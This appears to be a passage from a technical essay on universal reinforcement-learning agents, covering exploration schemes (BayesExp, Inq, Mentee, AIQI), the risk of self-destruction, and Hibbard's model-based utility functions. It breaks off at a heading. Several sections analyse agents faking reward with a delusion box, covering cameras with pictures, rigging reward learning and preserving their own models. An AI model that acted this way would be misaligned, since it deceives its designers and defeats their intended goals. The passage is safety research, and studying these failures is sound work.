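1. It works out its effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, which is the number of steps after which only a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the weight on future rewards remains.
2. It finds the plan from which it expects the most information over that horizon.
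3. If it expects more than $\varepsilon_t$ from this plan, it follows the plan for the whole horizon and ignores reward.
4. Otherwise, it takes the one action that AIXI would take and then decides again.

The exploration bursts have to last a whole horizon because some discoveries take many consecutive steps. For example, an agent can't learn what is at the far end of a tunnel if it always turns back halfway.

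In the door example, opening the door would give the agent 0.97 bits of information, so BayesExp opens it once its threshold falls below that. In the button example, a new attempt long after step 100 offers up to about 0.08 bits. AIXI doesn't try again because the information isn't worth the lost reward, but BayesExp does once its threshold has fallen far enough. If that attempt comes at step 1,000 and fails, later ones offer at most about 0.011 bits, so BayesExp waits for a lower threshold before trying again.

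Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon grows slowly enough that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ becomes negligible compared with $t$. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can learn only a limited amount, so the number of exploration bursts is at most some constant divided by $\varepsilon_t$. Each burst lasts about $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so the condition ensures that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

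For example, suppose each step again counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and let $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$. After a million steps the threshold is 0.001 and the horizon is 66 steps, so the ratio is 66,000, or 6.6% of the elapsed time. After a trillion steps it is 0.013%. (The constant multiplies both figures and may be large.)

Outside the bursts, no plan within the horizon offers much information, so the agent must already predict the results of every plan well. The plan it thinks best for reward is then close to the best one. But at the start of a burst, the agent is about to ignore reward for nearly its whole horizon, so its value may be far below the best achievable. The bursts become rarer but may never stop, so the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable goes to zero on average but may still be large at some late steps.

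### The limits of deterministic agents

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under any computable discounting scheme, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable worlds, so this shortcoming isn't specific to BayesExp.

The proof uses a world with two actions, where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. Each step again counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Whenever the agent is about to choose "down" three times in a row, its value is at most about 0.36, when it could be 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some step $T$. A second world is identical except that, after $T$, "down" gives a reward of 1 from the third time in a row onwards. The agent never discovers this, because after $T$ it never chooses "down" three times in a row. Its value stays at 0.5 or less, while always choosing "down"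 would have a value of 0.81.

They also proved that no computable policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal, because if the policy is computable, so is an environment that predicts the agent's next action and rewards only a different one. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal either. Under one such scheme, half of the discount weight at step $t$ is on roughly the next $t$ steps, so exploring for a whole horizon takes up a fixed share of the agent's life.

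The proof about "up" and "down" needs a definite step $T$ after which the agent stops exploring. An agent that makes random choices may not have one. For example, if it starts a three-step exploration with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, that probability goes to zero, but the agent still starts about 14 explorations in the first million steps and never stops for good.

Such a fixed schedule isn't enough in general, though. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that tries it with probability $1/t$ expects to try it

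$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1$$

time in its entire life, so it may easily miss what is behind it. A slower schedule would fail with a door that opens even more rarely. The agent needs to explore when there is something to learn.

### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent that does this. They call it the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It considers "expeditions" of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan from which it expects the most information over $m$ steps. At each step, Inq may start a new expedition or continue one that it could have started $k$ steps ago. It takes the action that this expedition prescribes with probability

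$$\rho(m,k) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\right\}.$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Inq expected, at the start of the expedition, to gain from the whole of it, and the constant $\eta$ sets how inquisitive the agent is. The other term is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. If Inq doesn't explore, it takes the action that maximizes expected reward.

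Unlike BayesExp, Inq doesn't commit to finishing an expedition. At every step, it decides at random whether to continue. The probability of taking each step is at most 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/12 for a two-step one, so Inq completes a two-step expedition this way with probability at most 1/144. For a three-step expedition, the limit is 1/46,656. Exploration is therefore slow, but the agent's value doesn't drop sharply whenever it starts to explore.

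Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. The proof relies on the prior having finite entropy, which limits the total information Inq can expect to gain. Suppose Inq's probability of taking each step of the best $m$-step expedition stayed above some $\delta > 0$ infinitely often. Each time, it would complete the expedition with probability at least $\delta^m$ and gain a minimum expected amount of information, so the total would be infinite and exceed this limit. The probability must therefore go to zero. As a result, the best expedition of every length becomes uninformative, so Inq has learned to predict the results of any plan of that length. By then it also explores so rarely that it almost always takes the action that is best for reward.

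AIXI's prior has infinite entropy, so Inq instead weights each world in proportion to $2^{-K(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the world's shortest program and $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number.

This result is consistent with the 2011 impossibility theorem because Inq's policy is random. Inq may still take bad actions infinitely often, but its value is an average over its future random choices, so a detour barely lowers that value if Inq is very unlikely to make it. A deterministic agent that is about to make a detour is certain to make it, so its value is reduced by the full loss from the detour.

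The theorem also requires a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted. Geometric discounting satisfies this. Inq's forecasts become accurate over any fixed number of steps, but if the number of steps it cares about kept growing, that number could grow faster than the range over which its forecasts are accurate. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

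They also compared approximations of the agents in gridworlds with one reward dispenser. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, a method that picks a world at random according to the agent's beliefs and acts for a while as if it were real. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq did as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling acts randomly when it picks a world whose dispenser is too far away for its planner to reach.

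### The danger of trying everything

An agent that destroys itself on its first step, and then receives a reward of 0 whatever it does, is still asymptotically optimal, because the definition requires only the best that is still possible. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows that in a dangerous world, asymptotic optimality itself leads to disaster.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. One example is a robot that often passes a cliff and has jumped a few times from low ledges without gaining anything. Some computable world matches all of the robot's experience, but in it the next jump leads to maximal reward forever. If the robot never jumps again, it can't tell this world from the real one, and in this world it would fall short of the best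 achievable value forever. An agent guaranteed to approach the best achievable value in every computable world must therefore jump again. The same argument applies after every later jump.

Some of these plans are dangerous. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 500 attempts with a probability of at most about 0.7%, and this falls toward zero with further attempts. So with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or its destruction becomes "inaccessible", meaning that no recurring situation gives it a fixed minimum chance of causing its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated, because in our world almost any useful ability also gives its owner a way to self-destruct.

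The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world has a value approaching 1, the maximum, because an agent that had found near-maximal rewards that lasted forever could safely stop exploring. BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling try everything even without this assumption. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents in general, which escape destruction only if the share of their time in which it is possible falls toward zero.

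The theorem gives no time limit for the destruction, which could come long after any real machine would have stopped running. "Incapacitated" may also be too strong a word, since an agent with enough backup copies might be unable to destroy itself yet still be very capable.

A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that we don't need to explore so exhaustively, because we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen agreed that we can be fairly sure of this, but replied that with more realistic uncertainties, we still have to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

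### Letting someone else explore

The theorem makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more sensible. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But maximizing expected reward doesn't ensure that the agent takes the right amount of risk. Cohen points out in the forum discussion that almost every policy is optimal under some universal prior, so the outcome depends on the agent's prior.

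Cohen himself advises that an agent leave all exploration to a person or another trusted party. The 2020 paper presents such an agent, Mentee, which usually maximizes expected reward but sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching what the mentor does and what happens next, just as Inq explores more when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues proved that if Mentee has a bounded horizon and the mentor's policy is among those it considers possible, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its probability of deferring goes to zero.

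The experiments with Mentee used 10 by 10 gridworlds where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

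Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe, because it could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes there isn't one. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, and suggest that artificial agents may need a similar theory of "parenting". Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes are survivable (a broken arm but not a broken neck) until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

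### Random exploration in AIQI

AIQI, the 2026 agent that predicts its future rewards without modelling its environment, explores more crudely, without measuring what it could learn. At each step, it picks a random action with a fixed probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted value.

Kim and Lee proved that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. If each step is weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before and the tolerance is 0.1, their theorem allows a random action once every 1,000 steps. The gap between AIQI's value and the best achievable value doesn't shrink to zero, because the random actions continue to reduce its reward.

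The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct way to predict its rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's own future behaviour, which depends on its predictions, so the hypotheses have to cover AIQI itself. Kim and Lee note that a known mathematical device, the reflective oracle, makes this possible.

Random exploration can be extremely slow. If there are two actions and AIQI prefers the wrong one, the chance that it picks the other three times in a row is about one in 8 billion. Random exploration also does nothing to avoid danger. AIQI has a fixed minimum chance of carrying out any given short sequence of actions, so if it keeps returning to a situation where some such sequence would destroy it, it will eventually destroy itself.

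AIQI is also less suited to learning from someone else's exploration. If some policy can become optimal by learning from another agent's history, then AIXI can too. Kim and Lee proved that this is not always true of AIQI, which learns how well an action turned out when the other agent chose the actions that followed. They leave combining AIQI with knowledge-seeking to future work.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Main conditions |
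|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | when it expects exploring to increase its reward | not even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds | none |
| BayesExp | for a whole horizon when expected information passes a threshold | weakly asymptotically optimal | slowly growing horizon |
| Inq | at random, more often when it expects more information | strongly asymptotically optimal | bounded horizon |
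| Mentee | by letting a mentor act | eventually does at least as well as the mentor | bounded horizon, suitable mentor model |
| AIQI | by acting randomly at a fixed rate | eventually within a chosen tolerance of optimal | geometric discounting, hypotheses that cover its own behaviour |

### Better exploration and the delusion box

All of these agents still value only the reward they receive, so better exploration doesn't stop them from faking that reward. Ring and Orseau had to assume that a reward maximizer would explore enough to discover the delusion box. With Inq, this follows from the theorem. If the box is always available, the best achievable value is 1, and Inq's value must approach 1. When doing the task without the box yields less than that, Inq can approach 1 only by using the box.

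If BayesExp or Inq could act repeatedly in the four-action room, it would eventually choose TEST to see the switch. With nothing left to learn, it would then settle on BOX, as AIXI does, and the job would still not get done.

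## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

Better exploration doesn't keep a reward maximizer away from BOX. Hibbard proposed changing the utility function instead. His agent uses everything it has done and observed to build a model of what the world is probably like, and computes its utility from that model. The robot described earlier, whose utility is the probability that there is tea in the cup, is one such agent.

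Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight and silent, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs themselves, not the sight or sound of them. When he watches a film, what he sees changes his idea of a make-believe world but not his idea of the real one.

### The best program and its hidden states

AIXI considers a huge number of programs at once, and they may have nothing in common on the inside. A utility function that refers to things in the world needs something more definite to refer to. Hibbard's agent therefore picks the single most probable program for its history:

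$$q = \lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q'}\; P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q').$$

The programs can make random choices, and $P(h \mid q')$ is the probability that $q'$ returns the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. The agent selects the program that best combines a good fit to the history with a short length. Hibbard prefers one program that makes random choices to a mixture of deterministic ones because the mixture is arguably a more complex description of a random world. A drawback is that the agent ignores every other program, even one that scores almost as well.

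The chosen program has internal states, which the agent doesn't observe. Let $z$ be a sequence of these states, one for each step. Several sequences may fit the same history, so the agent averages over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a small program with two internal states, A and B, that starts in A. The agent takes three actions and observes 1, 0 and 1. Two sequences of states could have produced these observations. The program may have stayed in A for two steps and then moved to B, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024. Or it may have moved to B, back to A and to B again, with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. These add up to $P(h \mid q) = 0.224$, and the second sequence's share is 0.2/0.224, or about 0.89. If the utility is 1 when the program was in B after the first step and 0 otherwise, this history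 has a utility of about 0.89, even though the agent never observed the state directly.

The agent plans with the usual recursion and uses $q$ to predict its observations. A reward maximizer that also used $q$ would still use the delusion box, so any difference in behaviour comes from the utility function.

### The training period

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so they write it as a description that the agent later matches to something in the model. Until step $M$, the agent follows a training utility function whose only purpose is to make it learn. It then switches to its mature utility function, which is computed from the model.

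Hibbard suggests letting the agent choose $M$ by checking how accurately its model predicts, or having designers estimate $M$ from experience with similar worlds. In a complicated world, the agent should keep learning after the switch, perhaps by alternating between the two utility functions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions Ring and Orseau's $-\rho(h)$ as a possible training utility. An agent with that utility can get stuck watching noise, so the information-seeking utility would be safer in a random world.

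Both of Hibbard's examples depend on the agent trying the delusion box during training, because otherwise it can't learn what the box does.

### Guessing a variable it never sees

The first example is a world with three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.99\\ \text{the opposite} & \text{with probability } 0.01\end{cases} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

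The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The agent has two displays, which show $s$ and $v$. It never sees $r$, but at each step it guesses the value of $r$, and its mature utility is 1 if the guess matches $r$ in its model and 0 if not. It can also switch on a box that makes both displays show whatever the agent chooses. Neither the guesses nor the box affects the hidden variables.

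The agent first has to discover that $r$ exists. As long as $s$ follows its usual rule, the displays usually repeat a cycle of seven steps. Two variables have only four combinations of values, too few to represent seven positions, so there must be at least one more variable. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the position it would have reached without the interruption, so something behind the displays must have continued to update while the box was on.

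Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He still says only that the agent is "very likely" to learn them. For example, if the rare exceptions in $s$ coincided with one of the agent's actions, the agent might learn a model in which that action causes them.

Once the agent has the right model, its utility is the probability that its guess is correct. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives this as 0.99 if the agent watches the displays and 0.5 if it keeps the box on, though by the rules above an agent that watches can always be right, because $r$ is an exact copy of the value of $s$ that it saw one step earlier. The rules also imply that keeping the box on makes the next guess less reliable gradually, with reliability falling to 99% after one step, about 66% after 100 steps and about 55% after 200.

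The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent leaves the box off. Hibbard proves this for this agent in this world.

### Guessing what comes next

In the second example, a single display shows a hidden variable $s$ directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps, and then a fair coin toss sets it again. (Two other hidden variables act as the counter.) The agent predicts the next value of $s$, and its utility is 1 when the prediction matches $s$ in its model. It can be sure of three steps out of four and has to guess the other, so Hibbard gives its average utility as

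$$\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = 0.875.$$

If it keeps the box on, it loses track of $s$ and is right only half the time.

The old behaviour returns if the prediction has to match the display instead of $s$. The agent can then make the box display whatever it predicted, so it is right every time.

| The prediction has to match | Box off | Box on |
|---|---|---|
| the display | 0.875 | 1 |
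| the hidden variable in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

(The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value before it predicts the next one. In the order of moves that Hibbard's framework uses, it has to commit itself one step earlier, which lowers the figure to 0.75. The box is still the better choice in the first row and the worse one in the second.)

### The job in the four-action room

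For the four-action room, let the utility be 1 if the job is done in the agent's model and 0 otherwise. WORK always completes the job, so its value is 1 whether or not the pay signal arrives. BOX, TEST and NOISE leave the job undone, so their values are 0, and the agent chooses WORK. None of the earlier agents chose WORK while BOX was available.

BOX can produce the same observation as a paid job: a blank display and a pay signal of 1. A history ending in that observation has a utility of 1 if the action was WORK and 0 if it was BOX, although the two histories are otherwise identical.

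This is easy in the room example because we gave the agent a correct model of BOX. How we write the model also matters. If a single program sets the switch at random at the start, the switch's position is a hidden state and the agent remains unsure of it. If we write two programs, one for each position, the agent must pick one and will then treat the position as known. This choice doesn't affect WORK, but it would affect an agent whose plans depended on the switch.

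### Utility that depends only on the world

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that some broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He does offer a general reason why an agent would avoid it, which is that the agent can raise its utility only by sharpening the probabilities in the formula for $u(h)$, and it must keep observing the world to do that.

That reason fits both examples, because the agent earns utility by guessing correctly. But people mostly want other things from a machine. Hibbard illustrates a more realistic utility function with "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". An agent with this function gains no utility just from becoming more certain.

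Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that John Smith is healthy, and it can run a test that is right 90% of the time. The table compares this agent with one that has to guess whether he is healthy.

| | Before the test | After "healthy" (66% of the time) | After "ill" (34% of the time) | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that he is healthy | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
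| Probability that the best guess is right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The test is worth 0.2 to the guesser, but it is worth nothing to the agent that cares about John Smith's health unless that agent can act on the result.

The top row follows from a general law. If the utility depends only on the state of the world, then for any action $a$

$$\sum_o P(o \mid ha, q) \sum_z P(z \mid hao, q)\,u(z) \;=\; \sum_z P(z \mid ha, q)\,u(z).$$

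The left side is the utility the agent expects to have after seeing the result, and the right side is what it expects before seeing it. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the law with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee witnessed. If an accused woman ran away, that proved her guilt, and if she stayed, the devil had prevented her from leaving. A consistent reasoner can't count both as evidence of guilt, because if one raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it.

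*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) works through a case with a range of possibilities, which we can think of as a coin of unknown bias. The analyst estimates that the coin lands heads half the time. After two more tosses, the estimate will be 2/3, 1/2 or 1/3, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The average of these new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 1/2, the same as the original estimate.

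### Faked evidence

This law gives a better reason than Hibbard's for expecting the agent not to fake its observations. (The argument in the rest of this subsection isn't in his papers.)

Suppose the agent programs the box to show John Smith jogging. Its model predicts that picture with certainty whether he is healthy or ill, so seeing the picture leaves the probability at 0.7.

The agent might instead pick a test that usually brings good news. Suppose the test reports "healthy" for everyone who is healthy and for 90% of those who are ill. Good news then arrives 97% of the time. But the agent knows how the test works, so good news raises the probability only to 0.72 and bad news lowers it to 0, which keeps the average at 0.7.

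Only an action that changes the state of the world itself can raise the right side of the equation. Giving John Smith a medicine that works would raise it, but tampering with cameras, tests or displays would not unless it also affected his health.

The argument has three conditions. The utility must depend on the state of the world, not on the agent's opinion of it. The agent must use the same model to predict its observations and to interpret them. The model must also correctly identify which actions are fakes.

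### What observation is worth

If faking evidence gains the agent nothing, collecting real evidence helps it only by changing what it does. A free observation before a decision never lowers expected utility, and raises it only if the result might change the decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out this standard result in *The Value of Knowledge*. It is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, though Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

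Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each possible result, instead of having to choose one action for all of them. They could still choose that one action every time, so looking can't do worse on average.

Suppose that a robot's utility is 1 if there is a good cup of tea at the end, and that pouring works 80% of the time. Pouring again fills an empty cup with the same 80% chance but spoils a full one. If the robot can't see the cup, it should stop after the first attempt, with an expected utility of 0.8. If it can look, it stops when the cup is full and pours again when the cup is empty:

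$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96.$$

Covering its camera with a picture of a full cup would lower the robot's expected utility by 0.16. But if the robot could do nothing after its first attempt, it would be indifferent to covering the camera. If, in that case, looking also used a little electricity that the robot could use for something else, it would stop looking.

Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes the observation doesn't disturb what it measures. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to learn correctly from what it sees. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of every experimental result, so he would have no reason to want the experiment.

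### A world with nothing left to observe

Hibbard concedes that his argument fails in a deterministic world. Once the agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can predict everything that will happen, so it no longer places a higher value on continued observation. If we remove the 1% exceptions from the first example, an agent that knows its place in the cycle will always know it, and would guess $r$ correctly with the box on or off.

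This does no harm in itself, because the agent still gets its utility as the designers intended. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent could learn to predict it perfectly.

But the agent's behaviour depends on whether its *model* is deterministic, and a model can be deterministic when the world isn't. Suppose, in a case that isn't among Hibbard's examples, that the exceptions happen once in 10,000 steps and that training lasts 1,000 steps. The agent then has a 90% chance of seeing no exception during training. If it sees none, the most probable program will have no exceptions in it, since leaving them out makes it shorter and improves its fit. The agent sees no value in the displays and may switch the box on and leave it on. After 10,000 steps, its guesses are right about 66% of the time, but the probability under its model is still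 100%, because the agent can't discover its errors with the displays covered.

An agent that kept all its programs would be less vulnerable to this problem. It would still give some weight to programs with rare exceptions, so it would see at least a little value in checking.

### Refitting the model

The law about expected evidence holds for an agent that keeps one model, or that keeps all its models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule, but not for an agent that picks the most probable program again after each observation. In Hibbard's 2012 definition, $q$ is the best program for the history $h$ whose utility the agent is computing. Taken literally, this means the agent refits its model for every future it considers.

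The following example, also not Hibbard's, shows how that could go wrong. An agent looks after a greenhouse, and its utility is 1 if the plants are healthy and 0 if they are sick. Two programs fit its history. The plants are healthy in the first, which has a weight of 0.4, and sick in the second, which has a weight of 0.6. The second program is more probable, so the agent's utility is 0. The agent can now take a blurred photograph, which looks green 90% of the time if the plants are healthy and 50% of the time if they are sick.

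| Photograph | Weight of the healthy program | Weight of the sick program | Best program | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not taken | 0.40 | 0.60 | sick | 0 |
| green | 0.36 | 0.30 | healthy | 1 |
| brown | 0.04 | 0.30 | sick | 0 |

The agent predicts with the sick program, so it expects a 50% chance that a photograph will be green. It expects a utility of 0.5 from taking the photograph and 0 from not taking it, although the photograph doesn't help the plants. If the result is green, the agent has a reason not to take another, because a brown one would make it return to the sick program. An agent that kept both programs would have an expected utility of 0.4 whether or not it took photographs.

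*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) studies two ways of predicting with a single best program. The static method finds the best program for the past and uses its forecast. The dynamic method finds a new best program for each possible next observation and compares the resulting weights. In the greenhouse, the dynamic method gives the green photograph a probability of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 and the brown one 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, which add up to 1.1. The sum exceeds 1 because the method selects the best program separately for each outcome, which is also what the photographing agent exploits.

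Poland and Hutter prove that the forecasts of both methods converge to the truth if the true distribution is among the candidates, but the guaranteed bounds on total error are exponentially worse than for a full mixture. Their setting has no actions, so their proof does not settle whether an agent that chooses its own evidence would also converge.

### Rigging what the agent learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn what to value while they act. It calls the learning process "riggable" if the agent's choice of actions can change the result it expects, and "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world determine the result and the agent only discovers it.

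Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, worth 10 against 1 for medicine. If both parents are sure to agree, asking either reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its career by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother.

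Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable learning process can't be rigged. Their proof averages over possible worlds by Bayes' rule, as in the law of conservation of expected evidence. A model-based agent that kept every program, each with its own fixed utility function, would meet their definition of uninfluenceable. The greenhouse agent rigs its learning, because its chance of ending up with the healthy program depends on whether it takes the photograph.

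It isn't enough for the average to stay the same, though. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally gets its reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can switch to being rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the switch. The agent still switches, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

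### How Hibbard's later work handles refitting

Hibbard's later work uses the static method. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a companion paper, the agent finds the best program for its actual past and keeps that program for every future it considers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* does the same. The utility function there has two arguments, the past history $h_m$ that determines the model and the longer history $h$ that the agent is judging:

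$$u(h_m, h) = \sum_z P\big(z \mid h, \lambda(h_m)\big)\; u_{\lambda(h_m)}(h, z).$$

In the greenhouse example, the agent now uses the sick program throughout its planning. A green photograph wouldn't change its utility, so it has no reason to take one just to get a more favorable model.

The agent refits its model from time to time, perhaps at every step, but it doesn't allow for this when it plans, so it can't recognize the value of experiments that would tell one program from another. The greenhouse agent would treat its plants for a disease without checking whether they have it, even if checking had no downside and the treatment harmed healthy plants. AIXI would check, because its recursion includes what it would learn. Hibbard's agent has to rely on its training period to provide the information that it wouldn't seek through such experiments.

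Refitting the model also creates what *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes as an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The definition requires the agent to update its model, which also updates its utility function. But the agent chooses actions using only the future values of its current utility function, so it might calculate that it should remove the updates from its definition.

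*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion using causal diagrams. In its version of Hibbard's proposal, the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, which are stored as a list of numbers. One model might store 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its present model, but one that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no incentive to influence the next one. Both claims assume that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

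*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* offers two remedies. The first is to use two agents. One observes the world and fits a model but takes no actions, so it can't steer what it learns. The other receives the model and acts. The designers can let the first agent observe for as long as they like, which should improve the initial model but leaves open what happens when the model is later updated.

The other remedy is an agent that learns which actions are valuable from a record of its past actions and their scores. It computes each action's score with the model it had just *before* that action. If an action led the agent to adopt a model that gives higher scores, the action's score would still come from the earlier model, so the agent would learn no preference for such actions. The disadvantage is that the earlier model may be less accurate. If it was wrong about how a camera works, the agent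 will also misinterpret what the camera showed after the action. Hibbard acknowledges that he has no proof that this agent will keep to its designers' intention as it develops.

### Errors in the model

All of this assumes that the agent's model is roughly right. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

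Some errors in the learned model would look like wireheading, however. If the most probable program for the four-action room were one in which BOX completes the job, the agent would choose BOX and assign itself a utility of 1. In Hibbard's examples, the agent avoids this error because it can switch the box off again and see that the hidden variables kept changing independently of the box.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a gridworld where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area but can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The pictures move with the agent, and if it tries to add a fifth, they all fall off. To predict what the agent will see after they fall, a model must keep track of where the real diamonds are. Even then, if the reward function misinterprets some of the model's belief states, the agent may earn reward by getting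 into one of them.

If the pictures could never come off the lens, the agent might have no such evidence. A program in which the agent creates real diamonds could then predict its observations as accurately as one in which it covers the lens with pictures, and the agent would choose the shorter program.

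## Where the utility function comes from

An agent can have an accurate model of its world without knowing which part of the model represents the tea, the patient's health or the finished job. Hibbard's agent has to find that part by matching its model to a description the designers wrote beforehand.

### Matching a description to the model

How far designers can define a model-based utility function depends on what they know about the world. If they know it completely, as with chess, they can program the model themselves and write the utility function in terms of it. If they know nothing about it, they can't write such a function. Hibbard places our world in between. It is too complicated to program in advance, but designers know that it contains people, buildings and money, and they can describe these with text, images, recordings or tables of numbers. The description of a person might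 include a name, an address and photographs.

Other objectives also require designers to know something about the world. Someone who designs a goal seeker has to know which observations indicate success. Hibbard argues that even reward requires such knowledge, because designers who can rely on a world to reward the right actions already know something important about it.

In Hibbard's example with two displays and three hidden variables, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed" on either display. The displays show $s$ and $v$, so only $r$ fits. If the model had two hidden variables, none would fit, and Hibbard accepts that an agent without a match may fail or may keep learning in the hope of finding one. If it had four, two would fit, and he gives no rule for choosing among several matches. He assumes that a matching algorithm exists and expects designers to know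 enough about the world to write descriptions that fit.

Even a unique match can be wrong. Suppose the agent's model replaced $r$ with $x$, which records whether $r$ and $s$ differ. The model would make exactly the same predictions, because $r$ can be worked out from $x$ and $s$. But the variable missing from the displays would now be $x$, so the agent would get its utility from guessing $x$. That doesn't happen in Hibbard's example, because the rules for $x$ are longer and the agent prefers short programs. But the shortest program for our world may not have a separate part for each thing we care about.

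*Natural Latents (2025)* gives conditions under which two agents can translate between their hidden variables when they agree on the probabilities of all observations but may explain them differently. Roughly, a variable is sure to translate if it accounts for all the correlation between different observations and one can still work it out when any one observation is missing. For example, the temperature of a bath explains why several thermometers agree, and we can work it out without any one of them. The theorems still hold under small departures from these conditions. They guarantee that a translation exists, but the designers still have to find it.

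Checking a match is also difficult. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a drone streams camera and laser-scanner readings to a person. Both have the same readings, but the drone may be much better at inferring the size and shape of nearby objects. The person never observes the objects themselves, so a training objective can depend only on what the person does observe. Designers face the same problem when they try to confirm that an agent has matched "tea" to the right part of its model.

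### When the agent replaces its model

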